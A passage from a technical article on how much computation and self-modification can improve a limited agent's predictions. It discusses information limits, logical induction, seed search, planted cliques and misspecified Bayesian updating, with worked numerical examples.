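- Every decision strategy that is achievable with Z is also achievable with D.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their prior and loss function, does at least as well with D as with Z.

An agent's rewritten internal state Z is a garbling of its record D, so Z cannot be better than D for any decision. Rauh and colleagues explain that this implication is easy to prove. Someone who has D can run the same procedure to produce Z, then do whatever the holder of Z would have done.

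Proving that only garblings are inferior in every decision problem is harder. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves it geometrically. The strategies achievable with D form a convex set. If Z allows a strategy outside this set, a flat surface separates that strategy from the set, and the surface's coefficients define a decision problem in which Z gives the higher payoff. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

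The theorem assumes that the decision-maker uses the signals correctly. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) describes a class of non-Bayesian updating rules under which a more informative experiment can lead to a lower payoff. Suppose an agent has one of the 80% signals but mistakenly counts it as three independent ones. It will give the signalled value a probability of 64/65 and lose 1.22 bits on average, compared with 1 bit if it ignored the signal and 0.72 bits if it counted the signal once. A program that predicts better after discarding data was therefore misusing the data, and correcting the mistake would help more than discarding the data.

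Blackwell's theorem covers processing done after the observation. Rauh and colleagues show that a change made before the observation can also help. In their example, swapping which of two states a noisy instrument reports without error raises the expected payoff from 1.40 to 1.45. An agent with a fixed record can no longer make such a change, because the instrument has already produced its readings.

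### Levin's law for a single record

A real agent has one record and lives in one world, so an average over possible worlds may seem beside the point. The computer scientist Leonid Levin developed a version of the limit that applies to individual objects and needs no probabilities for W or D. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. The algorithmic mutual information between two objects is the number of bits one saves by producing them together:

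I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

Two copies of the same novel share almost all their information. A novel and a long list of coin flips share almost none.

Now suppose a program q turns the record x into a new internal state z, and y is a full description of some part of the environment. Gács and colleagues prove that

I(z : y) ≤ I(x : y) + K(q) + constant

where the constant depends on the programming language. One way to produce y from x is to run q, which gives z, and then produce y from z. The shortest program that leads from x to y is therefore at most about K(q) bits longer than the shortest one that leads from z to y. If z makes y much easier to produce than x did, then q must be complex.

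The K(q) term is necessary because q might contain part of the answer. If y is a 1,000-bit description of a lock's wiring, a program that prints y adds all 1,000 bits, but is itself about 1,000 bits long. A 100-bit program can add no more than about 100 bits.

An agent cannot avoid this limit by writing q itself. If it derived q from its record and its original code, one can treat the entire history of rewrites as a single run of the original program. The complexity of that program limits the total gain, however many rewrites the agent performs. Running time makes little difference. If an outsider stops the program at an arbitrary step, specifying that step adds some complexity, but at most about 114 bits even for a step number around 10³⁰.

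Random processing could add information by luck, as when a guess at the setting of the ten-switch lock happens to be right. According to Gács and colleagues, the probability of gaining d bits this way is at most about 2^−d, so the chance of gaining 20 bits is at most roughly one in a million. Levin (1984) explains the law in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

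Levin had already stated such laws for infinite sequences in *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth)* (1974), but without proofs. Vereshchagin supplied the proofs in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019). The law is hard to apply to an actual machine because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

### Knowledge built into the program

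The chain from environment to record to internal state leaves out the original program. This is harmless only if the program contains no information about W that is missing from the record. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, include background information B among the inputs. In the notation used here, their version is

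I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D, B)

Suppose the programmer of the three-signal agent measured the hidden bit and left the reading in a file that the agent has never opened. The instrument is right 95% of the time, independently of the signals. If the agent rewrites itself to read the file, it should follow the signals when they are unanimous and the file when they split. It will then be right 0.512 + 0.48 × 0.95 = 96.8% of the time. This exceeds the 89.6% limit without a new observation, because the file was already among the agent's inputs.

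The limit for a real program may likewise be far above what its own sensor record would allow. For example, a weather program may contain equations that physicists worked out from centuries of observations. When it derives a better forecast from those equations, it uses information from those observations. Not every built-in assumption contains such information. Zenil and colleagues warn against treating a general preference for short explanations as if it were a set of observations about the particular mechanism under study.

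### How far below the limit?

All agents with the same inputs have the same limit, but some can be much further below it than others. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list that contains a single 1 at an unknown position and 0s everywhere else. If the list has 1,024 entries and every position is equally likely, the complete list carries 10 bits about the position. An agent with the whole list in memory has, on average, 0.011 bits after reading the first entry, 5.5 bits after 512 entries and all 10 bits after 1,023. It receives no new data during this process. Computation increases its usable information, the part that a limited predictor can exploit, while the total stays at 10 bits.

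An agent often cannot calculate its own limit. The 89.6% figure depends on each signal being right 80% of the time and on the errors being independent. If the second and third signals were always copies of the first, the majority vote would be right only 80% of the time, and the crude agent would already be at its limit. An agent that doesn't know how its signals arise can't tell whether it could gain 9.6 percentage points or none.

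Isomura derives an upper bound on how much information an internal state can have lost. When the observations are discrete, the loss is at most the uncertainty about the record that remains for someone who knows the internal state. An agent that can reproduce its record exactly has therefore lost nothing. This includes the agent that has stored all 1,024 entries and read none of them, even though its guess about the position of the 1 is no better than chance.

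## How can computation alone improve a limited agent's predictions?

Suppose an agent has to predict the 87,653rd decimal digit of π before a screen displays it. If the agent has not calculated the digit, the sensible forecast gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10, for a log loss of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits whichever one appears. A home computer can calculate the digit in about a second. The agent can then give the correct digit a probability of 1, which reduces its loss to zero without it observing anything new.

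Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use this digit to separate two kinds of uncertainty. They imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a known program. Someone may be unable to predict the output because they don't know the input, which could depend on an unseen coin toss, or because they haven't worked out what the program does. Thinking alone can resolve the second kind of uncertainty, which includes not knowing a digit of π, but it can't reveal the result of the coin toss.

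Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so it cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. Under its rules, a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Since "1 + 1 = 2" is certain and implies every true mathematical statement, all of those statements must have probability 1, and a forecast of 1/10 for the right digit violates the theory.

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. That same year the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a relaxed theory, in which the requirement applies only once the person has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this leaves open which probabilities to assign before the proof. Hacking's theory permits a probability of 1/10 that the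 digit is 7, but it doesn't explain why 9/10 would be unreasonable. One natural answer, which they trace to Savage, is to use the rate at which similar claims turn out to be true.

Like the woman at the unmarked clock, the π agent expects another distribution to predict better than its own. She needed a second look at the clock to write that distribution down, but the π agent can find it by calculation. It estimates that putting all its probability on a particular digit now would be a terrible mistake, while calculating first would save 3.32 bits.

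### Searching for a seed

The π agent needed no observations, but more often computation helps an agent use observations it already has. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random string, the seed, into a long sequence that looks like coin flips. Suppose an agent knows the generator's program but not its 40-bit seed, and has to predict the next output bit after seeing 100 of them.

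There are 2^40 possible seeds, about 1.1 trillion. A wrong seed reproduces the 100 observed bits with probability about 2^−100, so the expected number of wrong seeds that fit is 2^40 × 2^−100 = 2^−60, or about one in 10^18. Exact inference therefore identifies the seed with near certainty, and an ideal agent would predict every later bit.

Now suppose a limited agent has time to test only 2^30 seeds. It finds the right one with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise has to guess, so its accuracy is

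1/1,024 + 1,023/1,024 × 1/2 = 50.05%

With 1,024 times more computation, the agent could test every seed and predict almost perfectly. At a billion tests per second, the smaller search takes about a second and the full search about 18 minutes. Most of the improvement comes in the last few doublings of the smaller search. Accuracy is 51.6% after five doublings, and the tenth raises it from 75% to nearly 100%.

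This gain can be far larger than the gain from a better prior. An ideal agent that starts with equal weights on all the seeds has a weight of 2^−40 on the true one, so its total excess loss is at most 40 bits. A limited agent that doesn't find the seed loses about one bit on every output, or about a million bits over a million outputs.

A better algorithm can replace additional hardware. If every output bit is the sum, modulo 2, of certain seed bits, the record gives 100 linear equations in 40 unknowns. Provided the equations determine the seed, the agent can find it by Gaussian elimination in roughly 40³ = 64,000 steps instead of testing a trillion seeds. A 256-bit seed would take about 17 million steps. An agent that rewrote its inference algorithm this way could predict the generator on its existing hardware.

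Cryptographers design generators to resist such shortcuts. They call a generator secure if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. An algorithm is polynomial-time here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the existence of such generators depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

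With a secure generator and a 256-bit seed, about 2^156 seeds would fit a record of 100 outputs. A record of 400 would almost certainly fit only the right seed, but testing every seed at 10^18 per second would take around 4 × 10^51 years. The table assumes a record of 400 outputs throughout and shows the accuracy on the next bit.

| Source of the bits | 2^30 seeds tested | 2^40 seeds tested | Exact inference |
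|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with a 40-bit seed | 50.05% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Secure generator with a 256-bit seed | 50% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No amount of computation improves predictions of the fair coin, and no feasible amount improves predictions of the sequence generated from the 256-bit seed. Since no feasible test distinguishes the two sources, an agent that does not know which one it faces cannot find out by examining the record. It therefore cannot tell whether it predicts poorly because it lacks computation or because it lacks information.

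### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of information that depends on what the predictor can do. Let V be a class of permitted predictors, each of which turns an observation X into probabilities for an unknown Y. A member of V must also be free to ignore X. Write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) for the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information is the difference:

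I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the mutual information.

Their main example is decryption. Suppose an agent intercepts an order encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, and wants to predict whether an opponent will attack tomorrow. Both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, and the order, once decrypted, gives the right answer 90% of the time. Let V contain predictors that can interpret ordinary text but cannot break the cipher. With the encrypted order, their average loss is still 1 bit, so the usable information is zero. With the decrypted order, their average loss is 0.469 bits, so the usable information is 0.531 bits. The mutual information is 0.531 bits in both cases, because someone with unlimited computing power and the public key could work out either version from the other.

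Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Data Checklist*, arguing that processing makes existing information more usable but creates none. The second description is more accurate, because the inequality concerns mutual information, which decryption doesn't change. Usable information can increase only if the processing includes a step that the predictors in V cannot perform themselves. If V also contained every predictor that first decrypts the order and then interprets it, decrypting the order beforehand would add no usable information.

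Usable information normally doesn't exceed mutual information, but it can if the predictors in V do badly without X. Suppose the limited agent is given the generator's 40-bit seed. The agent's loss on the next million outputs falls from a million bits to zero, so the seed provides a million bits of usable information. But the mutual information between the seed and those outputs is at most 40 bits, because an ideal agent without the seed would lose at most 40 bits on them.

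Researchers can estimate usable information by training one model with the input and another without it, then comparing their log losses on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues did this for a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The language model T5-base extracted 0.969 bits from the pairs, out of a possible 1.58. When the researchers hid every word the two sentences did not share, it extracted 0.289 bits.

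Zenil and colleagues propose a related measure, accessible information, which depends on a computational budget b. It is the highest mutual information between an unknown mechanism and the output of any procedure the agent can run within that budget. Increasing the budget never lowers accessible information, but the data-processing inequality always limits it.

Their formula for the list with a single 1 in an unknown position also fits the search for a seed, because each test either finds the seed or rules one out. With n equally likely candidates and b tests, the agent has obtained

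log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits

For the 40-bit seed this comes to 0.04 bits after 2^30 tests, 20.5 bits after 2^39 and 40 bits after a complete search.

The measure only makes sense if one restricts what the procedures may output, as Zenil and colleagues do. Otherwise a procedure that copied the record would obtain all 40 bits immediately. Even with the restriction, bad predictions can still score well. A program that always predicts the opposite of the truth has as much mutual information with the truth as a perfect one, but its log loss would be infinite. Usable information is defined by log loss, so it avoids this problem.

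### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

A self-modifying agent also has to find its new predictor, which can be much harder than running it. Suppose a secure generator always uses the same 256-bit seed. A fast program with that seed written into it can predict the output perfectly, but finding that program could take longer than the age of the universe. Finzi and colleagues criticise usable information for limiting the time a predictor takes to run while ignoring the time needed to find it.

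They propose a pair of measures based on the shortest total description of the data. Take every program P that can compute probabilities for the data X, and draw samples from them, within T steps. Choose the program P* that minimises

length of P in bits + average log loss of P on X

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and its average log loss is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a limited observer can use, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. Fair coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program already predicts them as well as possible. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

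The definition counts a stored seed as part of the program's length. In their experiments, Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities with neural networks and count the computation used for both training and prediction. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. This area is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time, and small when the network learns everything at once or learns nothing.

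They prove that if a secure generator expands k random bits into n, the time-bounded entropy of its output is almost n bits, although its ordinary entropy is at most k. They argue that computation can create information in this sense. But the extra bits are random only to a limited observer. They make the data harder to predict and contain nothing about the world outside the generator.

Computation can also produce structure that a limited observer can learn. Finzi and colleagues show this with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. They ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the final row from the first. They estimated the two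 measures for a dataset of 100 million tokens per rule.

| Rule | How training went | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss did not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | The loss fell slowly and kept falling | Medium | High |

The first row determines the last one under all three rules, so an ideal agent that knew the rule would never make an error. Finzi and colleagues describe the output of rule 30 as intractable to predict with limited computation. That holds for networks that have to produce the final row directly, but an ordinary program given the rule could apply it step by step and get the exact answer in 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates.

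Another of their experiments compared two transformers on rule 54, one that predicted the final row directly and one that wrote out intermediate rows. With little computation, the step-by-step version was worse, probably because it didn't have enough computation to complete the steps. Above a certain amount, it suddenly became better, and its epiplexity dropped sharply. According to the researchers, it had learned the simple rule, while the direct version had to accumulate a large collection of patterns and exceptions. Changing how a program computes can therefore matter more than training the old method further.

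The same researchers also tested a search similar to the search for a seed. They ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and trained a network to predict the result with between zero and five of the starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden, the loss eventually settled at h bits, which corresponds to 2^h equally likely ways to fill in the hidden cells. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network were trying every possibility and eliminating those that did not fit.

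A limited predictor may even be unable to follow Bayes' rule. Under the rule, the probability of two things together is the same whichever one is predicted first. Let x be a random string of n bits, and let y be the output of a one-way function that gives every such string a different n-bit output. A fast predictor can easily work out y from x, but not x from y. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a fast predictor is nearly perfect in the easy direction, then for some strings the joint probabilities it gives in the two orders differ by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n. They also trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30, a cellular automaton that researchers believe is one-way. The networks reached the lowest possible loss when predicting forwards, but not when predicting backwards.

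The gains from additional computation usually shrink as more is used. Finzi and colleagues calculate these gains with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how a network's loss falls as the network and its training data grow. With typical values for language models and a small compute budget, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to the budget raised to the power −0.07, so using ten times as much computation to train a larger network on more of the data removes about 15% of that part. With unlimited computation, the loss levels off at a floor that depends on the size of the dataset. A learning algorithm that used data more efficiently than this training method could get below that floor.

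### Planted cliques

For some problems, the data determine an answer that nobody knows how to find quickly. One example starts with a network of 10,000 people in which each pair is acquainted with probability 1/2, independently of the other pairs. Someone secretly chooses a group and introduces all its members to one another, forming what computer scientists call a planted clique. An agent has the complete list of acquaintances and has to predict who will attend the group's next meeting.

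If the group has 27 members, there are about 2^266 groups it could be, so the agent starts with 266 bits of uncertainty. The list removes nearly all of it. A group of 27 contains 351 pairs, so the members of an unrelated group would all know each other with probability 2^−351, and the expected number of such groups is about 2^266 × 2^−351 = 2^−85. The only other groups with a significant chance of fitting the list are those that replace one member of the planted group with an outsider who knows the other 26, and the chance that any such outsider exists is about 0.4%.

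A large group is easy to find by counting acquaintances. An ordinary person in the network knows about 5,000 others, give or take 50. Each member of a group of 500 knows about 250 more, so the members stand out. Each member of a group of 27 knows only about 13 more, which is within the ordinary variation, so the counts provide little more than 1 of the 266 bits.

In 1998 Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov described a better method, using the eigenvectors of a matrix that records who knows whom. It can find groups as small as about the square root of the number of people, here about 100. If the group has between about 27 and 100 members, the list determines who is in it, but nobody knows a fast method for finding them, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of people.

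With only 10,000 people, a slow method might be good enough. The agent could guess five members, discard everyone who doesn't know all five, and apply the eigenvector method to the few hundred people who remain. For a group of 27, this would take roughly 10^10 attempts, which a large computer could manage. For a group of 40 among a million people, the agent would have to guess about ten members at a time, which would take roughly 10^31 attempts.

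Similar gaps appear in ordinary statistics. Finzi and colleagues cite a result by Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet on detecting a pattern that involves only a few of many measured variables. Some procedures can detect it with the least data that could suffice, but every polynomial-time procedure needs more, assuming that planted cliques are as hard to find as they seem. An agent that can't gather more data may therefore have to use a slow method or miss the pattern, even though a fast method could work with plenty of data.

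Limited memory can have the same effect. Suppose each observation consists of n random bits and the sum, modulo 2, of a fixed, hidden subset of them. A learner can usually identify the subset from slightly more than n observations by Gaussian elimination, but storing them takes about n² bits of memory. Finzi and colleagues report Ran Raz's proof that any learner with substantially less memory needs a number of observations exponential in n.

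### Logical induction

An agent with limited computation also needs probabilities for statements it has not yet settled, such as the value of a digit of π it has not had time to calculate. The traditional argument for the laws of probability is that someone whose probabilities break them will accept a Dutch book, a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. But if a limited agent charges 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a certain digit is a 7, anyone who has already calculated the digit can take advantage of the price. To be safe from every such opponent, the agent would have to be logically omniscient, which no limited agent can be.

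Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement in two ways. They consider only opponents whose betting strategies a polynomial-time algorithm can generate, and they allow those opponents to make some money, as long as their profits have a limit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, set out the resulting market in four parts:

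- A theorem prover adds statements to a growing list of proven results, day by day.
- The agent announces a price between $0 and $1 for each statement, which is its current probability that the statement is true. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
- Traders respond to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell, and the agent has to accept them.
- A trader exploits the agent if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The possible values are those consistent with what the theorem prover has established so far.

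An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. Suppose an agent keeps setting a price of 15 cents for shares that pay $1 if a given digit of π is a 7. A trader could sell the agent one share for each of 10,000 digits and collect $1,500. About a tenth of the digits would be 7s, so the trader would pay out around $1,000 and keep about $500. The trader could repeat this forever, limiting its risk by waiting for earlier digits to be settled before selling more shares. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

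Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. Their algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, gives them limited budgets, combines their orders, and then looks for prices at which the combined orders can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without this condition, a trader could buy whenever a price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was 50 cents or more, and no price would make it stop trading.

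The criterion implies that every price converges over time, because a trader could profit forever from a price that kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and they are 0 only for statements the theory disproves and 1 only for statements it proves. A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

The limiting prices can also be used to predict a sequence of observations. They give any sequence at least a constant fraction C of the probability that the universal semimeasure gives it. The universal semimeasure is a weighted mixture of all computable predictors, and no program can calculate it exactly. The logical inductor's total log loss on any sequence therefore exceeds the mixture's by at most log₂(1/C) bits. This resembles the bound on a Bayesian agent's excess loss, but it applies to the prices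 an agent would reach after thinking forever.

None of these results gives a useful guarantee by a particular date. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so an agent can satisfy it while losing an enormous but finite amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether an agent is a logical inductor, so its prices could be nonsense for the first 10^100 days. They acknowledge that their results have "poor convergence bounds" and that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently, and they call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

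A guarantee about the limit gives little information about the time required, as the secure generator shows. Suppose the theorem prover also reports one output per day from a generator with a fixed 256-bit seed. A trader with that seed written into its code could profit forever if the prices stayed near 50 cents, so a logical inductor must eventually predict the generator almost perfectly. But if testing seeds is the fastest way to find the right one, the market would first need on the order of 2^256 steps of computation. The theorem gives the same guarantee for a generator with a ten-bit seed, which an agent could find in 1,024 tests.

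## What if the true process is missing from the agent's hypotheses?

The agent that allowed only the biases 1/3 and 2/3 settles on 2/3 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. It then loses an average of 0.685 bits per flip, while a predictor that knew the true bias would lose 0.469. The gap of 0.216 bits per flip remains however many flips the agent sees, and over a million flips it adds up to about 216,000 bits. The limit of log₂(1/w) on an agent's excess loss is infinite here because w, the prior weight of the true process, is zero.

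### Settling on the nearest hypothesis

The hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the true process builds up the least log loss over time, so Bayes' rule moves the posterior towards it. For the coin above, the divergence is 1.016 bits for a bias of 1/3 and 0.216 bits for a bias of 2/3. The odds in favour of 2/3 therefore grow by a factor of 2^0.8 per flip on average.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version of this result for large sets of hypotheses. However, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave examples in which the posterior does not settle on the nearest hypothesis, even though the prior gives weight to its neighbourhood.

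An agent can also become certain when it has no reason to prefer either hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) considers an agent that allows only the biases 0.2 and 0.8 and observes a fair coin. The hypotheses are equally wrong, but every extra head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by more than 100 in about 31% of runs, and the agent then favours one hypothesis by more than 2^200 to one. It loses 1.32 bits per flip, but would have lost only 1 bit if it had kept its equal prior weights and so predicted 1/2.

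### The alternating sequence

Suppose an agent has recorded 100 symbols, 0101…01, and has to predict the next one. Its only model treats the symbols as independent flips of a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior over the bias. The model's probability that the next symbol is 0 is (number of 0s so far + 1)/(number of symbols so far + 2). After 50 of each symbol, this is 51/102, or 1/2. Multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to each of the 100 symbols in turn gives 50! × 50!/101!, which is a log loss of 103.0 bits.

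The agent now adds a model in which each symbol depends on the one before. This last-symbol model has two unknowns, the probability that a 1 follows a 0 and the probability that a 0 follows a 1, each with its own uniform prior. It gives the first symbol a probability of 1/2. In the record, a 1 follows a 0 fifty times out of fifty, and the probabilities for these steps multiply to 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 50/51 = 1/51. A 0 follows a 1 forty-nine times out of forty-nine, which contributes 1/50. The whole record therefore has probability 1/2 × 1/51 × 1/50 = 1/5,100, for a log loss of 12.3 bits. The record ends in a 1, so the model predicts that the next symbol is 0 with probability 50/51, or 98%.

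The gap of 90.7 bits means the record favours the last-symbol model by about 2^90.7 to one. Even if the agent had given this model a prior weight of only one in a thousand, it would now be practically certain of it. If the alternation continues, the change cuts the loss on the next symbol from 1 bit to 0.03 bits without any new data. The order of the symbols was already in the record, so this doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality.

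The agent can detect the misfit only by comparing the coin model with an alternative. The low probability of its record does not reveal the problem, because the coin model gives the alternating sequence the same probability as any other sequence with fifty 0s and fifty 1s, including the most irregular ones.

### Raw data and summaries

Under the coin model, the order of the symbols doesn't matter, so an agent could store only the two counts, 50 and 50. They are a sufficient statistic for the bias and take about 7 bits of memory instead of 100. But about 10^29 sequences have those counts, and an agent that has deleted the original can't tell which one it saw.

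| | Coin model | Last-symbol model |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the full record | 103.0 bits | 12.3 bits |
| Probability of fifty 0s and fifty 1s in some order | 1/101 | 1/51 |
| Next symbol is 0, given the full record | 50% | 98% |
| Next symbol is 0, given only the counts | 50% | 50% |

The counts favour the last-symbol model by about 1 bit instead of 91. Adopting that model anyway would leave the prediction at 50%, because the counts and the model's prior are both symmetric between 0 and 1. An agent that expects to revise its hypotheses therefore has a reason to keep data that are useless under its current model. It can't choose a summary in advance that avoids this problem unless it already knows which models it will want to compare.

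### Weakening the update

Adding the right hypothesis is the best repair when the agent can think of it. If it can't, it may still be able to improve its predictions by changing how strongly it responds to evidence. One method raises each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. With η = 1/2, the two-coin agent would give the heads-heavy coin a probability of 2/3 after two heads, instead of 4/5.

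Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested this method in the published version of their paper, on a problem where ordinary Bayesian inference fails badly. The task was linear regression, which models a number as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. The true outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise, and the agent could choose among models that used from 0 to 50 of the inputs. In every model, the noise had the same variance at all data points. But a fair coin toss decided whether each actual data point was an ordinary one, with noise of variance 1/20, or an "easy" one, with every input and the outcome exactly zero.

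The agent's hypotheses included the correct weights, so only the assumption about noise was wrong. The easy points lay exactly on the correct line, yet over 30 runs the Bayesian posterior favoured models with far too many inputs. According to the 2014 version, the agent's average squared error was about three times the best achievable until it had seen around 100 points. The agent eventually recovered, but it needed much more data to do so with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. When the noise level was the same for every point, standard Bayes performed excellently with either number of inputs.

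The same agent did very well by log loss, however. The inequality behind the log₂(1/w) limit still holds if the best available hypothesis takes the place of the true process, so a Bayesian agent's total log loss can't be much worse than that of its best hypothesis, even when all of its hypotheses are false. In this experiment, the Bayesian mixture had beaten the best single hypothesis by more than 30 natural units (43 bits) by about the 90th point. If the agent's model and prior had been right, the probability of such a lead would have been below e^−30, or about one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call such a lead hypercompression. They could measure it because they had generated the data themselves and knew which hypothesis was best.

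The mixture did well because its hypotheses gave similar predictions when the inputs were zero and different ones elsewhere. Their average therefore had little uncertainty at the easy points and more at the others, which resembled the real pattern of noise better than any single hypothesis could. But the hypotheses had the wrong weights, so the average prediction was poor when measured by squared error.

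Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, SafeBayes, uses the old data to choose the learning rate, η. It tries 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computing the posterior from the earlier points and then averaging the hypotheses' log losses on the next point, weighted by that posterior. It chooses the η with the lowest total loss. Scoring the averaged prediction instead would reward hypercompression and lead back to values near 1.

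In one version of the experiment, with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4. With the wrong model, it needed roughly twice as many points to reach a given squared error as it did with a correct one, which is expected because half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their example to cause trouble, but they cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes clearly outperformed standard Bayes on daily temperatures at Seattle's airport and on air pollution data from London. They acknowledge in the supplementary material that there are problems with misspecified models that neither SafeBayes nor any other choice of η can handle.

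An agent that made this change to itself would thus predict more accurately by one measure but might predict less accurately by another. According to the 2014 version, standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares about log loss.

### Posteriors built for prediction

That reassurance compares the agent only with its best single hypothesis, and a fixed mixture of hypotheses can do better than any of them. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose choosing the weights on the hypotheses so that the mixture itself predicts well. They start from the fact that the Bayesian posterior is the set of weights Q that minimises

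average of the hypotheses' log losses on the record, weighted by Q, + KL(Q‖prior)

As data accumulate, the first term dominates, and the way to minimise an average of losses is to put all the weight on the hypothesis with the lowest one. The predictively oriented posterior minimises a slightly different quantity:

log loss of the Q-weighted average prediction on the record + KL(Q‖prior)

A mixture can have a lower loss than any of its members, so the weights may stay spread out no matter how much data arrives. The long-run losses, in bits per flip, for the agent that allows only the biases 0.2 and 0.8 are as follows:

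| True probability of heads | True process known | Bayesian posterior | Predictively oriented posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.322 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 1.122 | 0.971 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.522 | 0.522 |

If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the Bayesian agent ends up predicting 80%. The predictively oriented agent gives weight 2/3 to the bias 0.8 and 1/3 to the bias 0.2, which averages to exactly 60%. If the true rate is 80%, one of the hypotheses is true and the methods agree. If it is 90%, no mixture of the two hypotheses can match it, so the new method has no advantage. The new method wouldn't help with the alternating sequence either, because under any mixture of coin biases, the probability of the next symbol doesn't depend on the previous one.

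Weakening the update with a fixed η doesn't produce the same result. With η = 0.4, odds of 2^200 to one shrink to 2^80 to one, and the agent is still practically certain. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) makes this criticism of both Bayesian and generalised Bayesian methods. It applies the predictive approach to Kalman filters, which track a changing quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy readings. In a sense, this approach has the opposite aim to SafeBayes, because it deliberately exploits disagreements among the members of a mixture, which SafeBayes is meant to prevent.

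McLatchie and colleagues claim that their posteriors predict better than standard and generalised Bayesian ones. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) repeats the claim, but only under some regularity conditions. The method has no simple rule for combining the old posterior with one new observation, so an agent that discards its data after every update can't use it. Even for simple models the posterior has no explicit formula, so the 2026 paper develops an approximation that standard sampling algorithms can handle.

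### Hypotheses invented after the data

When the agent added the last-symbol model, it had already seen the record. It is not obvious that Bayes' rule allows the record to count in the new model's favour. In *Why I am not a Bayesian*, the philosopher Clark Glymour called this the problem of old evidence. Once an agent knows the evidence E, it gives E a probability of 1. Then P(E | H) is also 1 for any hypothesis H with a positive probability, and Bayes' rule yields

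P(H | E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

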